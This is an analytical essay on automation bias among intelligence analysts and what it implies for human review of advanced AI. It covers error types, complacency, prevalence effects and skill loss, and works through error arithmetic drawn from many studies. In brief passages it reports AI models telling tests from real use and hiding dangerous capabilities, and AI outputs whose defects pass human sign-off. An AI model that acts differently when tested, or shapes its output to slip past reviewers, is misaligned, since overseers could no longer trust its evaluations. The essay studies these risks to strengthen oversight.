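# Automation bias among intelligence analysts as evidence about human oversight of advanced AI

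## Deference to machines and the job of a human reviewer

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on a machine's output more than its accuracy warrants, even when contrary evidence is available. Psychologists described it in the 1990s in experiments with pilots in simulated cockpits, and researchers have since reported it among radiologists, medical students writing prescriptions and soldiers operating air-defence missiles. Many plans for using powerful AI safely keep a *human in the loop*, a person who must approve, or can stop, what the machine proposes. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) treats automation bias as a downside of that arrangement. Intelligence analysts have done similar work for years, checking machine alerts and identifications and, lately, text written by AI, and some have deferred to the machine when it was wrong.

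### What analysts get from machines

Intelligence analysts turn reports, images and intercepted communications into judgments for decision-makers. *AI and expertise*, by a counterintelligence analyst writing under the pen name Martin, describes intelligence as delegation. Policymakers and commanders rely on an intelligence service to observe and interpret for them, since a military planner cannot go and look at an enemy's missiles. Analysts who use software delegate in turn to the machine.

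The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA) analyses satellite and aerial imagery for the US government. Its software searches incoming images and sends analysts tip-offs and alerts, according to NGA's *GEOINT Artificial Intelligence*. Its Maven system detects and labels objects in images and video and points analysts to unusual activity. The agency gets millions of detections a day, according to its director in MeriTalk's *NGA Expands Maven AI System in Year of AI Whitworth Says* (2025). Reviewing one million of them at ten seconds each would fill the eight-hour shifts of nearly 350 people. One way to handle this volume is for the software to score and rank the detections, so that the analyst starts at the top and gets as far down the list as the day allows.

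The National Security Agency uses software to identify speakers and translate more than 90 languages so that its analysts can concentrate on the relevant fraction of millions of intercepts, according to The Cipher Brief's *AI Is Speeding Up Intelligence But Not the System Around It*. The CIA's OSIRIS platform uses large language models to summarise open-source material. In April 2026 the CIA's deputy director, Michael Ellis, said that AI "coworkers" would also draft key judgments and compare drafts with the agency's standards for analysis. "It won't do the thinking for our analysts," he added, according to Defense One's *CIA employees will get AI 'coworkers'* (2026). He also said that the agency had used AI to generate an intelligence report for the first time. Semafor's *CIA creates first intelligence report written without humans* (2026) describes that report as having no human involvement.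 Defense One's account does not go so far, and it is unclear how much anyone checked the report before it went out.

These outputs differ in how hard they are to check. An alert on a satellite picture comes with the picture, and a trained analyst can settle many cases in seconds. A translation is harder to check, because an analyst who does not know the original language has only the translation to go on. An analyst can check a summary of ten reports against the originals, but doing so properly means reading all ten, which is the work the summary was supposed to save.

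### The vocabulary of error

The psychologist Linda Skitka distinguished two kinds of mistake in *Automation*, her final report to NASA on five studies. An *omission error* is missing a problem because the machine did not flag it. For example, an analyst who opened only flagged images would miss a newly dug launch site under camouflage netting if the detector did not flag it. A *commission error* is acting on wrong advice from the machine, as when the software labels a truck as a missile launcher and the analyst reports a launcher.

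Neither mistake proves automation bias by itself. *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* (Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx, 2026) defines the bias as requiring contrary evidence, so a pilot who follows a wrong instruction with nothing to contradict it has made an error without showing the bias. The analyst with the truck shows automation bias if the picture plainly shows a crane on the truck bed and she still reports a launcher.

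*Automation complacency* is reduced monitoring of a machine that has usually been right. For example, an analyst might open the image behind every alert in January but, having found nothing wrong, open only one in ten by June. He may go months without making an error, because complacency causes harm only when the machine fails.

People also sometimes reject machine advice that is right, which is called *algorithm aversion*. For example, an analyst who has seen the software mistake a school bus for a launcher might reject its next detection when that one really is a launcher. Jovchevski and colleagues cite research in which people discounted an algorithm after seeing it err, even though it did better than human judgment. So how often a reviewer overrules the machine is a poor measure of oversight.

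### Not looking, and looking but deferring

When an analyst approves a wrong output despite available contrary evidence, she may never have looked at the evidence, or she may have looked and followed the machine anyway. Jovchevski and colleagues call the first *weak* automation bias and the second *strong* automation bias. They regard the weak form as a kind of negligence that overlaps with complacency. In the strong form, the person treats the machine's judgment as more authoritative than her own.

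Their example of the weak form is an experiment by Lyell and colleagues, in which 120 final-year medical students wrote prescriptions on a simulated system. In the simpler cases, wrong advice from the software raised commission errors by 65.8% compared with no advice, and one reason was that the students looked up less of the information that would have shown the advice was wrong.

For the strong form, Jovchevski and colleagues cite a study by Rosbach and colleagues, who had 28 pathology experts estimate the share of tumour cells in tissue samples, first alone and then with an AI system's estimate. In 67 of 560 assisted estimates, the experts gave up their own assessment for a contradictory one from the AI. Switching made 29 estimates better and 38 worse, and Jovchevski and colleagues count the 38 as automation bias. That seems too quick, because a split of 38 to 29 is not far from what chance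 would give, and an expert who has reason to think the software is at least as good as she is may sensibly switch when she is unsure. A reviewer of their paper raised a similar worry about confidence. They reply that trust is excessive when it exceeds what the system's real performance warrants, however unsure of herself the person feels. That is a fair reply, but it means that showing overtrust requires comparing how often the experts switched with how often the AI deserved it, and 67 cases are few to judge that by.

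Klingbeil and colleagues' experiment, a trust game between strangers, gives Jovchevski and colleagues better support. Among players who had already judged their partner very likely to let them down, 6% cooperated without advice, and 44% cooperated when given advice to do so that was labeled as coming from an AI. The same advice labeled as coming from a human expert had no significant effect. The players were laboratory participants rather than professionals with careers at stake, but the AI label alone seems to have led them to act against their own judgment.

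Putting contrary evidence on the analyst's screen may help someone who would not have looked for it, but it does little for someone who has already seen it and decided that the machine must be right.

### What a check requires

A reviewer can sign off on a machine's output without checking it. To check it, the reviewer needs evidence that does not come from the machine, the skill to judge that evidence, enough time and attention, and the authority to reject the output.

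Skitka's first study gave students with an automated aid ideal independent evidence for checking it. Eighty students monitored a simulated cockpit, half of them with an aid that announced events and recommended responses. The experimenters told those with the aid that it could fail, and that their gauges and other instruments were always accurate. So whenever the aid and the gauges disagreed, it was clear that the students should follow the gauges. Analysts rarely have a source they know to be always accurate. They have other reports of uneven quality, and sometimes a second AI system that has read the same reports. The second system's agreement adds little if both systems tend to make the same mistakes.

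The contrary evidence also has to be accessible to the reviewer. Jovchevski and colleagues count it as accessible only if someone with the expertise the role requires could recognise it as contrary. An original recording in a language the analyst does not speak fails that test, even if the analyst can open it with one click. Their condition also excludes cases where the workload makes checking impossible. They discuss Lavender, an Israeli system that produced lists of potential targets in the Gaza war. Analysts reportedly approved its outputs after as little as a few seconds each. Jovchevski and colleagues argue that if the analysts had no time to verify anything, the resulting deaths come from wrongful use of the system, not automation bias. This puts the blame on the people who set the pace, which seems right, but it makes no difference to a count of the wrong outputs that got through.

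Giving analysts more time and fewer competing tasks does not guarantee that they will pay attention. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010) reviewed the experiments and found complacency where several tasks compete for the operator's attention. But a later review by Lyell and Coiera, which Jovchevski and colleagues cite, also found automation bias in single tasks, such as reading scans for cancer.

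A human reviewer also needs the freedom to reject the machine's recommendation. In a survey of Canadian judges and lawyers, many respondents did not think risk-scoring software was especially reliable but still preferred to use it, because it lowered the personal and professional risk of their decisions. American doctors who prescribe against the recommendations of a system named NarxCare risk a reputation as overprescribers and even the loss of their licences. Jovchevski and colleagues, who report both cases, do not class them as automation bias, since the people involved need not trust the machine. An analyst in such a position might recognise the machine's error and still approve its output.

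### One false sentence, three readers

In a hypothetical case, ten reports about a foreign naval base arrive overnight, and an AI system condenses them into a paragraph. The paragraph includes the false sentence "Three sources confirm that two submarines left port on Tuesday." One of the ten reports is an intercepted phone call in which an officer tells his crews to be ready to leave on Tuesday, and two others repeat that call. A satellite photograph from Wednesday morning shows both submarines at the pier. The system reported an order to be ready as a departure and counted one source three times.

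The analyst has the best chance of catching the error, because she has all ten reports. If she opens the three that the summary cites, she can see that they share an origin and that nobody in them reports a departure. She will find the photograph only if she reads beyond the citations, because the summary does not cite it. Reading everything takes her perhaps forty minutes, while reading the summary takes one. The weak form of automation bias is to stop at the summary, and the strong form is to open the photograph, see two submarines, and decide that its date must be wrong because the system has been right for months.

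Her supervisor receives the draft containing the sentence along with many others. He can open the reports too, but with so many drafts to review he probably won't. The sentence looks better than most because it has a date and three citations, and software that compares drafts with professional standards might well pass it for the same reason. He can also use his own knowledge. He may ask out of habit whether the three sources are really separate, or remember that one of the submarines was in dry dock last week.

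The commander gets a single line in a briefing and none of the ten reports. He can catch the error only if his own information, such as a patrol aircraft's sighting, contradicts it, or if he asks how anyone knows and the question reaches the analyst. NGA has tried to make such questions more likely by labeling products that no person has touched "machine-generated GEOINT" (geospatial intelligence). Its director, Vice Admiral Frank Whitworth, explained in Breaking Defense's *'No human hands'* that the label lets commanders weigh the risk and ask more. He also acknowledged that targeting, warning and the safety of navigation may still need a human to double-check. But the label would not appear on the submarine sentence, because two people have handled and approved it before it reaches the commander.

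If the analyst, the supervisor and the commander each independently caught half of all false sentences, one in eight would get through. If the supervisor and the commander relied entirely on the analyst's reading, half would get through, though an organisation chart would still show three reviews.

### Counting what gets through

Three quantities measure how well such a review works. The *machine error rate* is the share of the machine's outputs that are wrong before anyone reviews them. The *catch rate* is the share of those wrong outputs that the reviewer detects. The *residual error rate* is the share of all outputs that are wrong and pass review, which equals the machine error rate times one minus the catch rate. Suppose an AI system writes 1,000 summary sentences and 50 are false, a machine error rate of 5%. If the analyst finds 30 of the 50, the catch rate is 60%. The other 20 pass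 review, so the residual error rate is 2%. For a detector, an image that the software wrongly leaves unflagged also counts as a wrong output.

Skitka's cockpit study fits this arithmetic. The aid failed on 12 of 100 events, giving no prompt on six and a wrong directive on the other six. On average, students with the aid missed 2.44 of the unprompted events and followed 3.92 of the wrong directives. They therefore caught about 47% of the aid's errors, leaving a residual error rate of a little over 6%, even though accurate gauges were in full view. Students without the aid missed only 0.18 of the same six unprompted events. Yet students with the aid handled more of the 100 events correctly overall, 88.67 against 83.68, because they did much better on the 88 events where the aid was right. Whether that is a good trade depends on whether all errors are equally serious, and in warning of an attack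 they aren't.

A reviewer who almost never finds a mistake has less reason to keep looking, so the catch rate may fall as the machine makes fewer errors. The question is whether this happens, and if it does, whether the residual error rate rises or still falls because there are fewer errors to catch.

Plans for overseeing advanced AI depend on whether human reviewers keep catching the same share of errors as systems improve. If they do, review cuts a good system's errors by the same proportion as a bad one's. If their catch rate sinks towards zero, people still approve the output but catch almost none of its errors, so the final error rate is roughly the machine's own. An agency might accept that for routine summaries if it knew the machine's error rate, but with the most capable systems it may not. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) says that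 models now more often distinguish tests from real use, so dangerous capabilities could go undetected before release. More of the burden then falls on whoever reviews the output afterwards. That person may have a lot to review, since Ellis expects CIA officers to manage teams of AI agents within a decade. Perry World House's *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading* says that the tools that lighten a person's mental load also encourage over-reliance.

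## Why a more reliable machine may get a weaker check

When a machine becomes more reliable, the person checking it may do so less well, for four reasons. She may decide that checking is no longer worth the effort, or come to trust the machine after a long run of correct outputs. Because wrong outputs are now rare, she may become less willing to call any output wrong. And with less practice, she may lose the skill to spot mistakes. All four can happen to a careful person, and she may be right that checking is no longer worth the effort.

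### Saving effort

A check is worth making only if the average loss it prevents is greater than the time, money or other resources spent on it. That average is the machine's error rate, times the chance that the reviewer catches an error, times the loss from an uncaught error. Suppose a check takes 1 minute and catches an error 80% of the time, and an uncaught error wastes 100 minutes. If the machine is wrong 5% of the time, each check saves an average of 0.05 × 0.8 × 100 = 4 minutes, so it is worth making. If the machine is wrong 1% of the time, each check saves an average of 0.8 minutes, which is less than it takes. The break-even error rate is 1 ÷ (0.8 × 100), or 1.25%.

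If the reviewer checks either every output or none, the rate of errors getting through jumps when the machine's error rate falls below that point. At a machine error rate of 1.3% she checks everything, and 0.26% of outputs are wrong and get through. At 1.2% she checks nothing, so the full 1.2% get through, more than four times as many. The total loss per output still falls slightly, from 1.26 (1 for the check and 0.26 for the errors it misses) to 1.2, so a reviewer who calculates correctly will stop checking and let more errors through.

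The result is different when a check can be more or less thorough, as many can. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, treats checking as a search in which the chance of not yet having found an error shrinks steadily with time. In his example, an error takes five minutes on average to find and ten to fix, and one that gets through leads to 600 minutes of lost time later. Checking is then not worthwhile if the machine's error rate is below about 0.85%. Well above that rate, a reviewer who knows the true rate should spend about 11.5 minutes less on each task for every tenfold fall in the machine's errors. The share of all outputs that still contain an error after checking stays at about 0.85%, so the better machine's only benefit is saved time. That share stays constant because of his assumption about how searching works, and under other assumptions it rises or falls. Opening the picture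 behind an alert is closer to an all-or-nothing check, but an analyst comparing a summary with ten reports can stop after three.

### Trust learned from a clean record

These calculations assume that the reviewer knows the machine's error rate. In practice she has to estimate it from experience, and a short run of correct outputs is weak evidence that the rate is low. If a machine is wrong 2% of the time, which is above the 1.25% break-even point, the chance that 50 outputs are all correct is still more than a third. Lijo gives a rule of thumb for how many outputs a reviewer must carefully check, finding no errors, to be 95% confident that the error rate is below some threshold. The number is about 3 divided by the threshold, which for 1.25% is about 240 outputs.

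Her record also contains only the errors she noticed. If the machine is wrong 5% of the time and she catches 30% of its errors, she will see an error rate of 1.5%. She will then check less, and the record will look even cleaner. Poor checks have the same effect. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) describes a study in which 36 people overseeing a coding agent felt confident while missing defects, because they ran generic tests that could not have revealed them.

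An obvious failure can make people more careful again. One participant in *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), a study of how people oversee AI agents, recalled that an AI's citation of a nonexistent article "snapped me out of it." But a subtle error won't restore an analyst's caution, and a long clean record may not reflect how the machine performs now, because the developer may have updated the software or the enemy may have changed its camouflage.

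Lijo also gives an example of a reviewer who thinks the machine errs a tenth as often as it does. The reviewer saves about 12 minutes on each task, but the extra errors turn that saving into a net loss equivalent to 33.5 minutes. Overestimating the error rate by the same factor causes about a fifth of that loss. Lijo tested the effect of misplaced trust on an AI reviewer checking financial briefs. When he told it that 3% of the drafts contained an error, though 30% did, it looked up nothing in 29 of 40 reviews, and 22.5% of the briefs went out with a wrong figure. When he told it the true rate, no briefs went out with a wrong figure. The test isn't direct evidence about people, but it shows that a wrong belief about reliability is enough to ruin a check even when the reviewer cannot get tired or bored.

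### Rare errors and the reluctance to call one

People tend to miss a larger share of the targets they are searching for when those targets are rare, which is called the *prevalence effect*. When a reviewer checks a machine's work, the rare targets are the machine's mistakes.

Signal detection theory separates how well someone can tell two things apart from how much evidence she wants before she speaks up. Every output leaves the reviewer with some degree of suspicion. Wrong outputs raise more suspicion on average, but some wrong ones look fine and some right ones look odd, so the two groups overlap. *Sensitivity* is the distance between the two averages. The *criterion* is the level of suspicion above which she rejects an output. The best criterion is the point at which her suspicion is β times as likely to come from a wrong output as from a right one, where

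β = (share of outputs that are right ÷ share that are wrong) × (cost of a false alarm ÷ cost of a miss).

Suppose the two averages are two standard deviations apart, and rejecting a good output does as much harm as passing a bad one. If half the outputs are wrong, β is 1, and a reviewer using the best criterion misses 16% of the errors. If only 1% are wrong, β is 99, and the best criterion requires so much evidence to reject an output that she misses 90% of the errors, although she can tell right from wrong as well as before. If she kept the old criterion, she would reject about 19 good outputs for every error she caught. But if passing a bad output does 100 times as much harm as rejecting a good one, β is about 1 even when only 1% of outputs are wrong, and she should again miss only 16% of the errors.

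Experiments on visual search fit this account. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) pooled 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rarer, people's criterion, or threshold for reporting a target, moved by about 1.8 standard deviations towards answering "nothing there". Their sensitivity, or ability to tell whether a target was present, did not reliably change. Radiologists and airport screeners did not differ detectably from novices. The 1.8 figure is probably too high, since smaller studies found larger effects.

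It is less clear how far the finding applies to analysts. The shift was larger when experimenters told people after every trial whether they had been right, and analysts rarely learn that. In some sorting tasks without such feedback, people shifted the other way and put more items in the rare category. People also don't always adjust as far as the theory recommends. In *Base-rate sensitivity through implicit learning*, where one category was more common than the other, the best β was 3, but participants averaged 1.34 under the better of two kinds of training. Most of these experiments resembled searching a satellite photograph for a launcher more than looking for a false sentence in a fluent summary.

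### Loss of practice

The psychologist Bainbridge described the fourth mechanism in *Ironies of Automation* (1983). The paper is mainly about industrial plants where automatic controls did the routine work and a human operator stepped in when something went wrong.

Bainbridge starts from the fact that skills fade without use, so an experienced operator who has spent years watching an automatic system may have become an inexperienced one. But the operator has to take over precisely when something unusual is happening, which takes more skill than average. Knowledge of how the plant behaves fades too, because people retrieve best what they use often, and they acquire such knowledge only by using it and seeing the results. Bainbridge worried that the automated systems of her day were "riding on" the skills of former manual operators, which later generations would not have. An imagery analyst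 who spent ten years counting vehicles by hand may judge a detector's output better than a successor who has only ever confirmed detections.

Having the operator only watch the machine does not solve the problem. Bainbridge cites studies showing that even a highly motivated person cannot pay effective attention for more than about half an hour to a display on which almost nothing happens. Requiring operators to keep a log doesn't help much, since people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. And if the designers installed the computer because it decides better than a person, the person has no good way to judge whether its decisions are right. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need intervention, may need the greatest investment in operator training.

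Bauer (2026), who runs a compliance firm, puts this into a formula in *The Institutional Window*. He assumes that people maintain their skill only by working through cases in which the AI fails, and lose it when they merely approve. The rarer the failures, the larger the share of cases they must then work through themselves. He calculates a share of 75% for software development, assuming that the AI fails 30% of the time, and 92% for radiology, assuming 10%. The direction seems right, but the numbers are probably too high, because a radiologist also learns from reading scans that the AI got right. Bauer also cites an observational study of experienced endoscopists. In colonoscopies done without AI, the share in which they found precancerous growths fell from 28.4% to 22.4% after they had begun working with it. Other researchers dispute whether the AI caused the fall, and the journal has published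 a correction.

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, apply Bainbridge's argument to AI agents, which carry out many steps on their own and ask a user for permission along the way. They argue that overseeing agents erodes the abilities that oversight requires. Loss of practice is the hardest of the four mechanisms to reverse. A reviewer who stopped checking to save effort can start again when her supervisor says the stakes have risen, but one who has lost the skill, or never had it, will not see what is wrong with the output even if she checks it.

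### When a better machine makes the result worse

A weaker check does not by itself mean more errors in the final product. Call 1 minus the catch rate the miss rate, so that the residual error rate is the machine error rate times the miss rate. When the machine improves, the residual error rate rises only if

new miss rate ÷ old miss rate > old machine error rate ÷ new machine error rate.

If the machine makes half as many errors, the share that human reviewers miss has to more than double before more errors get through, and if it makes a tenth as many, that share has to grow more than tenfold.

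| | Machine error rate | Catch rate | Miss rate | Residual error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large improvement, before | 10% | 80% | 20% | 2% |
| Large improvement, after | 1% | 30% | 70% | 0.7% |
| Small improvement, before | 2% | 70% | 30% | 0.6% |
| Small improvement, after | 1% | 20% | 80% | 0.8% |

In the first case the reviewer's miss rate is three and a half times as high, but the machine makes only a tenth as many errors, so fewer errors get through. In the second case the miss rate is about 2.7 times as high, but the machine still makes half as many errors, so more get through than before.

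The residual error rate can't exceed the machine's error rate, because a reviewer can't miss more errors than the machine makes. So if the new machine's error rate is below the old residual error rate, the new arrangement will have a lower residual error rate even if the reviewer stops checking. The large improvement meets this condition, since 1% is below the old 2%. The small one doesn't, since 1% is above the old 0.6%, and the reviewer has to keep catching at least 40% of the errors to avoid doing worse than before. The danger is therefore greatest where the old reviewers were good and the improvement in the machine is modest. For example, if a careful team catches 95% of the errors of a machine that is wrong 2% of the time, the residual error rate is 0.1%. If a machine that is wrong 0.5% of the time replaces it and the team stops checking, the residual error rate rises to 0.5%, five times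 as high.

The prevalence effect alone may be too weak to cancel a large improvement in a machine's reliability. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* reports that in the original experiment by Wolfe and colleagues, people missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one and 30% when 1% did. Misses still fell from 3.5% to 0.3% of all images.

The limit on residual error also has gaps. It does not count the new errors a reviewer adds by overruling the machine when it was right. It also does not cover work that machines take over from people. If analysts got 95% of identifications right by hand, and their agency gives the job to an unchecked machine that gets 90% right, errors double. Finally, the limit applies only to the rate of errors, so the total can still rise. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) gives the example of a review agency that receives three times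 as many applications because of AI. Its screening also improves, so it wrongly approves only half as large a share of them, but harmful approvals still rise by half. The same could easily happen to an agency that buys a better detector in order to search far more images.

### What the averages hide

Error rates count every error equally, but a missed missile launcher does far more harm than a misspelled place name. Suppose a machine produces 10,000 outputs with 1,000 errors, 50 of them serious, and the reviewer catches 80% of each kind. Ten serious errors get through. A better version makes only 100 errors, but 40 of them are serious because the improvement removed mostly trivial ones. If the reviewer now catches 30% of each kind, the total number of errors getting through falls from 200 to 70, but the number of serious ones rises from 10 to 28.

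Some errors, such as those caused by good camouflage, may fool both the machine and the analyst who checks it. Suppose a machine makes 100 errors, and an analyst catches 90% of the 80 easy ones and 10% of the 20 hard ones, or 74 in all. If engineers then fix 70 of the easy errors, she catches 11 of the remaining 30. Her catch rate has fallen from 74% to 37%, although she is as careful as ever and fewer errors get through (19 instead of 26). So a falling catch rate doesn't prove complacency, and telling her to concentrate harder would do little about the errors that are left.

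*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) points out that if a second AI system checks the first and fails in the same ways, the amount of verified work can look stable while the true quality falls.

Other errors survive because they look right. Developers commonly train language models on human feedback. If a reviewer marks down the errors she notices and rewards the ones she misses, training will tend to leave the errors that pass review, and Mitchell and colleagues warn of this kind of feedback loop. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026) describes results from AI research agents that look clean but have a defect the human can't see when signing off. In intelligence, an opponent also wants the error to happen. A force that hides a launcher from satellites is trying to fool both the software and the analyst, and if it succeeds, the average catch rate for ordinary mistakes does not apply to that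 case.

### Is it rational to check less?

A natural reply is that falling vigilance is often sensible. An analyst who spends her morning rereading accurate summaries has less time for reports that no machine has read. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) argues that when the consequences of a missed defect feel remote, shallow review becomes rational even for someone who means to be careful. Participants in *Looks Fine to Me* said they deliberately checked more when the stakes were high and less when they were short of time. In Lijo's test, the AI that drafted the briefs made no errors of its own in 140 of them. Given the costs he had set, checking was worthwhile only if more than 4.5% of briefs contained an error. The 140 clean briefs were enough to show with 95% confidence that fewer did, so skipping the review would have been the right call.

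The size of the problem is also in doubt. In a fact-checking experiment in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2026), people put in less effort when the AI was confident, but their own judgment became only slightly less precise. Their bigger mistake was giving the AI too little weight. *A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments* calculates how often an operator with several tasks should look at the automated one, and finds that the best strategy is the same however reliable the automation is. In a simulated cockpit, participants with very reliable automation strayed from that strategy at first but became more efficient over time, which does not fit the idea that they were becoming complacent.

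I think the reply works when the person deciding how carefully to check bears the full consequences of a mistake and knows how often the machine makes one.

 

Often neither is true. Suppose again that a check costs 1, catches 80% of errors, and an error that gets through costs the agency 100. If the reviewer bears only a tenth of that loss, checking is worthwhile for her only when the machine's error rate is above 12.5%, compared with 1.25% if she bore all of it. With a machine that is wrong 8% of the time, each check saves the agency 6.4 on average but is worth only 0.64 to her, which is less than it costs.

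Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi (2026), in *Delegation and Verification Under AI*, show that this gap can make work worse when the machine improves, even without bias. In their illustrative numbers, a worker gets a task right 75% of the time, and success is worth 14 points more to her than failure. Suppose that the effort of doing the task by hand is as bad for her as losing 2.5 points, and that she is too poor at spotting errors for checking to be worthwhile. If the AI is right 50% of the time, delegating loses her 0.25 × 14 = 3.5 points and saves 2.5, so she does the task herself. If the AI improves to 65%, delegating loses her only 1.4 points, so she delegates, and the share of tasks done correctly drops from 75% to 65%. Success is worth 26 points to her institution, which gives her effort less than a third of the weight she does, so her delegating loses it 2.6 points and saves it 0.75.

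The reply also assumes that reviewers choose how much attention to pay. They don't choose Bainbridge's half-hour limit on watching a quiet display, or the loss of a skill, so they may intend to catch every serious error and still miss some.

Besides catching errors, checks show whether the machine is still as reliable as it was, and they keep the reviewer in practice. A calculation that weighs each output separately leaves out these two benefits. An analyst who rightly stops checking a machine that is wrong 1% of the time will not find out if an update raises its error rate to 5%, unless someone keeps sampling its outputs or plants known mistakes among them.

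By the same calculation, it is worth continuing to check for the gravest errors. If letting an error through is a million times worse than doing a check, checking is worthwhile until the machine is wrong less than once in 800,000 outputs. By Lijo's rule of thumb, showing that level of reliability would take about 2.4 million checks that find no errors, and even those would prove little about a system that can tell when someone is testing it.

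## Experiments that vary how reliable the machine is

An experimenter can test whether people check a more reliable machine less effectively by giving similar people machines of different reliability and counting the errors they miss. Few experiments report both the share of machine errors that people caught and the error rate that remained after their checks, and several of the best-known ones varied something other than how often the machine was right.

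### Steady machines and uneven ones

Much later work on complacency builds on an experiment that Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh published in 1993. Participants did several simulated cockpit tasks at once while automation handled one of them, watching for malfunctions, and sometimes failed at it. The automation's reliability stayed constant for some participants and varied during the session for others. After about 20 minutes, the constant-reliability group was much worse at noticing the automation's failures than the variable-reliability group. When watching for malfunctions was the only task, participants noticed the failures very well, and it made no difference whether reliability was constant or variable.

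The comparison is between steady and uneven machines, not between more and less accurate ones. Suppose one detector finds 75% of launchers every day, while another finds 90% on one day and 60% on the next, so that both average 75%. An analyst who works with the uneven detector is regularly reminded that it fails, while an analyst who works with the steady one may settle into a routine. If the analyst with the steady detector misses more of its failures, that shows the effect of steadiness. To measure the effect of accuracy, an experimenter would have to compare her with an analyst whose detector finds 95% every day.

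In their 2016 review, Lyell and Coiera screened 890 papers and kept 40, six of them from health care. They report more automation bias when a machine's accuracy is constant than when it varies. The review is often cited as evidence that people rely more on more accurate machines, but it did not make that comparison. The studies it covers also measured automation bias in very different ways, and few reported whether the bias was statistically significant compared with a control group.

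Still, the two comparisons are related, because a very accurate machine can't vary much in accuracy. A machine that is right 75% of the time on average could be right 100% of the time in one half of a session and 50% in the other, but if it is right 99% of the time, its worse half can't fall below 98%. So whatever makes people careless with steady machines probably applies to nearly perfect ones too. That is an inference from the 1993 result, though, and the size of the effect could be quite different.

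Bailey and Scerbo (2007) tested simulated systems that rarely failed. People monitored demanding displays less well as the system became more reliable, and they monitored the system less well the more they trusted it. Studies of this kind have trouble measuring precisely how often people catch failures, because a system that fails once per session gives only one observation per participant. If 10 of 20 people catch the failure, the true catch rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 30% to 70%.

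Recent papers often treat it as settled that reviewers check less when errors are rare. For example, *Flow-by-Flow* assumes this when estimating reviewers' workload. The direction of the effect is probably right, but the older experiments don't show how much less people check at each level of reliability.

### Fewer errors to find

Many experiments on automation bias compare right advice with wrong advice. In the cockpit study described earlier (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999), students caught about 47% of their aid's errors. Every student with an aid had the same one, which failed on the same 12 of 100 events. The study therefore shows how an imperfect aid affects people compared with no aid, but not how a better aid would have affected them.

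The experiment with medical students has the same limit. Besides the commission errors described earlier, *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* reports that the students missed prescribing errors when the software gave no alert and made far fewer prescribing errors when the alerts were right. These results show how much harm a wrong alert does, but not whether each wrong alert would do more harm if one alert in a hundred were wrong than if one in three were.

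The search experiment by Wolfe and colleagues (2005), mentioned earlier, varied how often images contained a target, but it involved no machine. The table adds the experiment's middle condition, in which 10% of images contained a target, and lists the results beside Skitka's, treating each target as if it were a machine error.

| Experiment | Share of items with an error or target | Catch rate | Uncaught, as a share of all items |
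|---|---|---|---|
| Skitka and colleagues, aid in a simulated cockpit | 12% | 47% | 6.4% |
| Wolfe and colleagues, common targets | 50% | 93% | 3.5% |
| Wolfe and colleagues, uncommon targets | 10% | 84% | 1.6% |
| Wolfe and colleagues, rare targets | 1% | 70% | 0.3% |

Wolfe's participants missed targets in a smaller share of all images as targets became rarer, but the experiment could hardly have shown anything else. Targets became fifty times rarer, while a miss rate of 7% can grow at most about fourteenfold before people miss every target. To see total error rise, an experimenter would need a smaller change, such as a machine whose error rate falls from 2% to 1%.

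What people believe about a machine also affects how they use it, apart from what they see it do. In one experiment, people classified cases with help from a decision aid. The experimenters told one group that the aid was right 100% of the time, another 90% and another 80%, and told a fourth group nothing about its accuracy. Only the group told 100% followed the aid consistently. They took half as long, looked at half as many sources of information, and typically got everything right. In the other groups, the aid barely changed how people looked at the evidence, and they made more mistakes than the aid would have made alone.

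This suggests that people don't reduce their checking in proportion to a machine's stated accuracy. They kept checking at 90% and largely stopped at 100%. Their behaviour changes somewhere between those figures, and a highly capable AI's accuracy would probably fall in that range. The result also comes from people who had just read the accuracy figure, whereas an analyst who has worked with a 95% accurate system for a year and noticed none of its errors may treat it as if she had been told it was 100% accurate.

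### Recruiters with a better AI

Fabrizio Dell'Acqua's study of recruiters (2022) is the best-known experiment in which a better machine led to a worse result. He asked 181 professional recruiters to assess job applications with help from an AI whose quality he varied. Those with the better AI put in less effort and judged applicants less accurately than those with the worse one. Agarwal and colleagues, who compare his results with their own, say that disclosing more precise AI assessments cut effort by nearly 40%.

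In terms of the arithmetic in the previous section, the recruiters lost more by paying less attention than they gained from the better advice. This can happen only if the recruiters' own judgment adds a lot, because a recruiter whose reading of an application contributes little can stop reading and still do better by following a better AI. The result matters most for work in which the human reviewer knows something the machine doesn't, as an analyst does when she remembers that a submarine is in dry dock.

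This is one study of one kind of decision, and the recruiters may have had less to lose from a careless answer than an analyst whose name is on a report. But they were professionals doing something close to their normal work, so the effect is hard to dismiss as one found only in students.

The *International AI Safety Report* cites a larger experiment, in which 2,784 people checked an AI's suggestions in an annotation task. The researchers varied the quality of the first three suggestions, whether people had to correct the errors they flagged, and whether they earned more for accuracy. People who had to supply corrections accepted more wrong suggestions. This fits the idea that reviewers try to save effort, since rejecting a suggestion took them more work than accepting it. People's attitudes to AI predicted their performance better than age or other demographic traits, and sceptics caught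 more errors.

The experiment is weaker evidence about reliability itself, because changing three suggestions at the start changes a person's first impression of the machine but hardly affects the overall error rate. It does suggest that an agency could lower its analysts' catch rate without changing the software, by requiring them to fill in a form each time they reject an alert.

### Fact-checking with an AI that states its confidence

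Agarwal and colleagues at MIT and the University of Pennsylvania studied an AI that was more reliable on some cases than on others and that told people which cases those were. They recruited 1,501 American adults online, and each judged 30 statements as true or false. The AI (OpenAI's GPT-4o, without internet access) gave a probability that each statement was true. The researchers had calibrated these probabilities, so about 80% of the statements rated 80% likely to be true were true. Participants could search the web, earned 35 cents for each correct answer and had a chance of winning $20. After each answer they learned whether they had been right.

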